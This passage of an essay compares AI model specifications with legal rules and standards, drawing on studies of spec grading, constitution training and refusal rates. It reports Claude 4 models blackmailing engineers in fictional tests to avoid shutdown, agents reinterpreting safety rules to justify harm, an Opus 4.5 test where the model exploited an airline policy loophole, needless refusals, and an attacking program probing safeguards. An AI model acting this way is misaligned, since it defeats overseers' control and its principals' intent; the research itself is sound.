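OpenAI's audit suggests that even its own models do not always interpret the Spec as its drafters intended. Guo and Wolfe gave the grader the whole Spec, which in theory was all it needed, but found that it graded more accurately with a short note explaining what compliance meant in each case. In one case, a business has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. According to the note, only a single haiku complies. Developers could measure transparency by removing such notes and counting how often the grader's verdict changed.

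Outsiders have less information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) complained that Anthropic used several training methods and that outsiders could not tell how much each one shaped the result. It also objected that the text left the model to balance conflicting principles itself, and so did not settle what Anthropic intended in those cases. *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends OpenAI's use of explicit rules partly because people can examine and question them. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models need laws just as people do, especially as the models become smarter.

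A published rule helps outsiders only if the model follows it. A model can also be predictable without applying the rule as its drafters meant it. For example, a model that treated every question about knives as a request for help with violence would predictably refuse to explain how to chop an onion.

Comparing several models does not solve this problem, because they may all resolve a real contradiction in the text the same way, so that nobody notices it (*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, 2026).

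### The cost of consulting the text

An inspector who applies Diver's medical tables has to consult them for every pilot. A developer can avoid most of these lookups by choosing where to put the text.

The simplest method is to include the specification with every request. *Model Spec Evals*, the instructions for OpenAI's testing software, reports a sample run of 587 prompts in which the model under test read about 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), or 85 per prompt. The grader, which also had to read the Spec, processed about 32.8 million, or 56,000 per prompt. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, reading the Spec would add almost 6 cents to the cost of each request, or about $56 million for a billion requests. Developers can reduce this cost by storing the processed text and reusing it.

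*Deliberative Alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes another method, training models to remember safety rules and reason about the relevant ones before answering. If this reasoning took 500 tokens per request, it would cost $500,000 over a billion requests at $1 per million tokens.

A developer can also train the model to answer as if it had read the text. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers gave a model a written constitution and questions that the constitution's rules applied to. They kept only the answers and reasoning consistent with the constitution, then trained the model on them with the constitution removed. After this training, the model needs no extra tokens to consult the rules.

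Training a policy into a model moves the cost from each use to the start, as when a legislature replaces a standard with a rule. It also makes changes more expensive. A business can edit a refund policy in its prompt in a minute, but a developer that has trained a policy into a model must retrain the model and check that nothing else has changed. Training therefore suits rules that apply to many requests and rarely change.

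When a model quotes a rule in its reasoning, a supervisor can check which rule it cited, although the text does not always show the reasoning that led to the answer. If the rule has been trained into the model, nobody can see which passage the model relied on, or whether it relied on any.

### Does training replace clear words?

Diver thought that agencies could give their staff less precise rules than they give the public, because agencies select, train and supervise their staff. Staff also have more in common with each other than members of the public do. An AI developer seems even better able to use less precise rules, because it can train a model far more intensively than an agency can train an inspector, and then use the same model in millions of conversations.

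But Diver made an exception for inspectors who work far from their supervisors, and models have shown a similar weakness. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The models in these tests worked on their own with tools such as email, but nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had not covered this situation well enough, so the models fell back on what they had learned from the text they were first trained on, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

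Claude Sonnet 4 was first trained on about 10,000 examples in which an AI in a similar situation did the right thing. The model's average rate of misbehavior in three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With more of these examples, about 85 million tokens in all, it fell to about 1 percent.

A very different set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

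Training can also teach the wrong meaning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a deliberately trivial example. They first trained one copy of a model on documents explaining that the AI valued affordable things, and another copy on documents explaining that it valued American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an AI preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Nobody could have predicted either result from the cheese conversations alone.

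Agencies face the same danger when they teach by example, but their inspectors may each draw a different lesson, and claimants who compare decisions will notice. Copies of one model will mostly repeat the same mistake, so it does as much damage as an error in the rule's text. The mistake is more predictable, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once, but measuring how often the copies agree will not reveal it.

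Diver saw training as partly a substitute for clear rules, but in these experiments training depended on them. To produce the advice examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite each answer to fit it better. When they skipped this step, the rate of misbehavior rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. A vague constitution would have given Claude less guidance for these rewrites. Developers may be able to leave the text out of each request, but they still need a good one for training.

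Developers also need to know whether a model has done more than memorize its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues found that the experimental models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail less and give better answers to open questions about their values. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. An agency would worry about an inspector who could describe official policy perfectly but gave a different answer when asked for his own view.

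### Rules, principles and reasons

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list in training. The largest models learned to be generally harmless from the single principle, but more detailed principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

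Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023) argued that legal standards were well suited to AI. Nobody can write an if-then rule for every situation a model will meet, but people who understand a standard can apply it to situations its drafters never imagined. Nay also claimed that AI reverses the usual costs of standards, which are cheap to write but expensive to apply. Teaching a model a standard would be expensive for the developer, but the model could then apply it cheaply.

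Teaching a standard no longer looks so expensive. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained models on 66 separate values, including "non-condescending engagement", which is as open as any legal standard. For each value, the researchers wrote a short specification, and a language model generated 5,000 example conversations from it. Rules need teaching too, as the other companies' long refusals show, so the cost difference between a rule and a standard is smaller than Nay's contrast suggests.

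It is harder to check whether a model has learned a standard than whether it has learned a precise rule. Researchers can check whether a refusal is one sentence long by counting. To check whether an answer is condescending, they need judges who agree on what condescension is and enough varied cases to find where the model goes wrong. Nay was right that a trained model can apply a standard with little computation, but the harm from misapplying it is also a cost.

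Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of rules and reasons. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules and what they required, another explained the reasons for each rule, and a third divided the rules into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on the same amount of material from each. Training on either of the longer versions reduced misbehavior in tests where a model acting as a company's email agent learned that it might be replaced.

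Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action, which Li and colleagues call "policy misuse":

| Text used in training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Diver and Kaplow compared fixed rules, open standards and detailed tables, none of which has to explain its purpose. Here the explanation reduced misapplication more than extra detail did. Explanations might help people too. An inspector who knew that the policymaker in the pilot example wanted to balance accidents against the cost of replacements would be less likely to ground someone for a trivial risk. But the evidence comes from only one set of five rules and one kind of test, and it doesn't show whether 500 pages of reasons would be better than five.

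Li and colleagues also got good results by training models on documents discussing a specification before training them on conversations that followed it. Misbehavior fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5 and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3. Training on examples with written reasoning, a method based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, reduced it only to 48 and 14 percent. But with many more examples, that method caught up on Qwen3, so it may have done worse partly because it needs more data.

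### The costs for a model

Each of Diver's cost headings has a rough counterpart for a trained model.

| Diver's heading | Counterpart for a model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Writing the text and turning it into training material and tests | 5,000 conversations for each value |
| Application | Computation for each answer, and supervision | About 56,000 tokens to grade one answer against the whole Spec |
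| Compliance | Adherence, and resistance to users who try to get around the rules | 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Over-inclusion | Needless refusals | 0.09 percent of harmless requests to Claude Opus 5 |
| Under-inclusion | Harmful help | 3.66 percent of harmful requests to Claude Opus 5 |

The last two figures come from the Opus 5 system card, which reports tests in seven languages. The harmless requests were on sensitive subjects, so a cautious model might have refused them. Both figures are for the model without special instructions. On Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions, harmful help fell to 1.46 percent but needless refusals rose to 0.47 percent. The same happened with the three other models that Anthropic tested both ways. Some of the change may be due to reasoning rather than the instructions, because the website version of Opus 5 always reasons before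 answering, while the other results include answers without reasoning.

Whether the instructions are worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 sensitive requests are harmful, and the instructions cause all of the change in the model's behavior. They would prevent 22 harmful answers and add about 376 needless refusals. They would then be worthwhile if a harmful answer did more than 17 times as much damage as a needless refusal. That ratio is easy to believe for advice on making a weapon, but less so for a slightly too detailed answer about dieting. If half the requests were harmful, the instructions would prevent 1,100 harmful answers and add only 190 needless refusals.

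The comparison with law is weakest for compliance. A driver slows down because he fears a fine, but a developer changes the model itself, rewarding some answers in training until they become more common. Clear wording matters at this stage because something has to decide which answers to reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, another language model compared each answer with the constitution and supplied the reward. If the judge in the CPR case had supplied it, the model being trained would have learned to withhold first-aid instructions.

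The person looking for a loophole is often the user, who has not gone through the training. Anthropic found that many of Opus 5's failures involved requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mockup. Diver expected clear rules to reduce evasion, which is doubtful here because a user can rephrase a request with almost no effort and see at once whether it worked. In one of Anthropic's tests of its cybersecurity safeguards, an attacking program could send up to 400 messages, detect which ones were blocked and go back to try another approach. It rarely succeeded, though it had far more attempts than a person trying to evade a law would get.

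A clear explanation can help someone evade a rule. When refusing to help coordinate fake social media accounts, Opus 5 sometimes explained its reasons at length and included details that could help the user avoid detection. A court that explains its decision also shows people what the law allows, but courts usually regard this as fair warning.

Sometimes the model finds the loophole itself. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which the model worked for an airline that did not allow changes to its cheapest tickets. To help a customer, the model upgraded the ticket to a class that allowed changes and then changed the flight. This followed the wording of the policy but defeated its apparent purpose, so the model would have passed an audit of adherence. When Anthropic stated the policy's purpose, the model stopped doing this. The airline could also have banned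 changes after an upgrade, but that would have closed only one loophole and penalized customers who had upgraded for some other reason.
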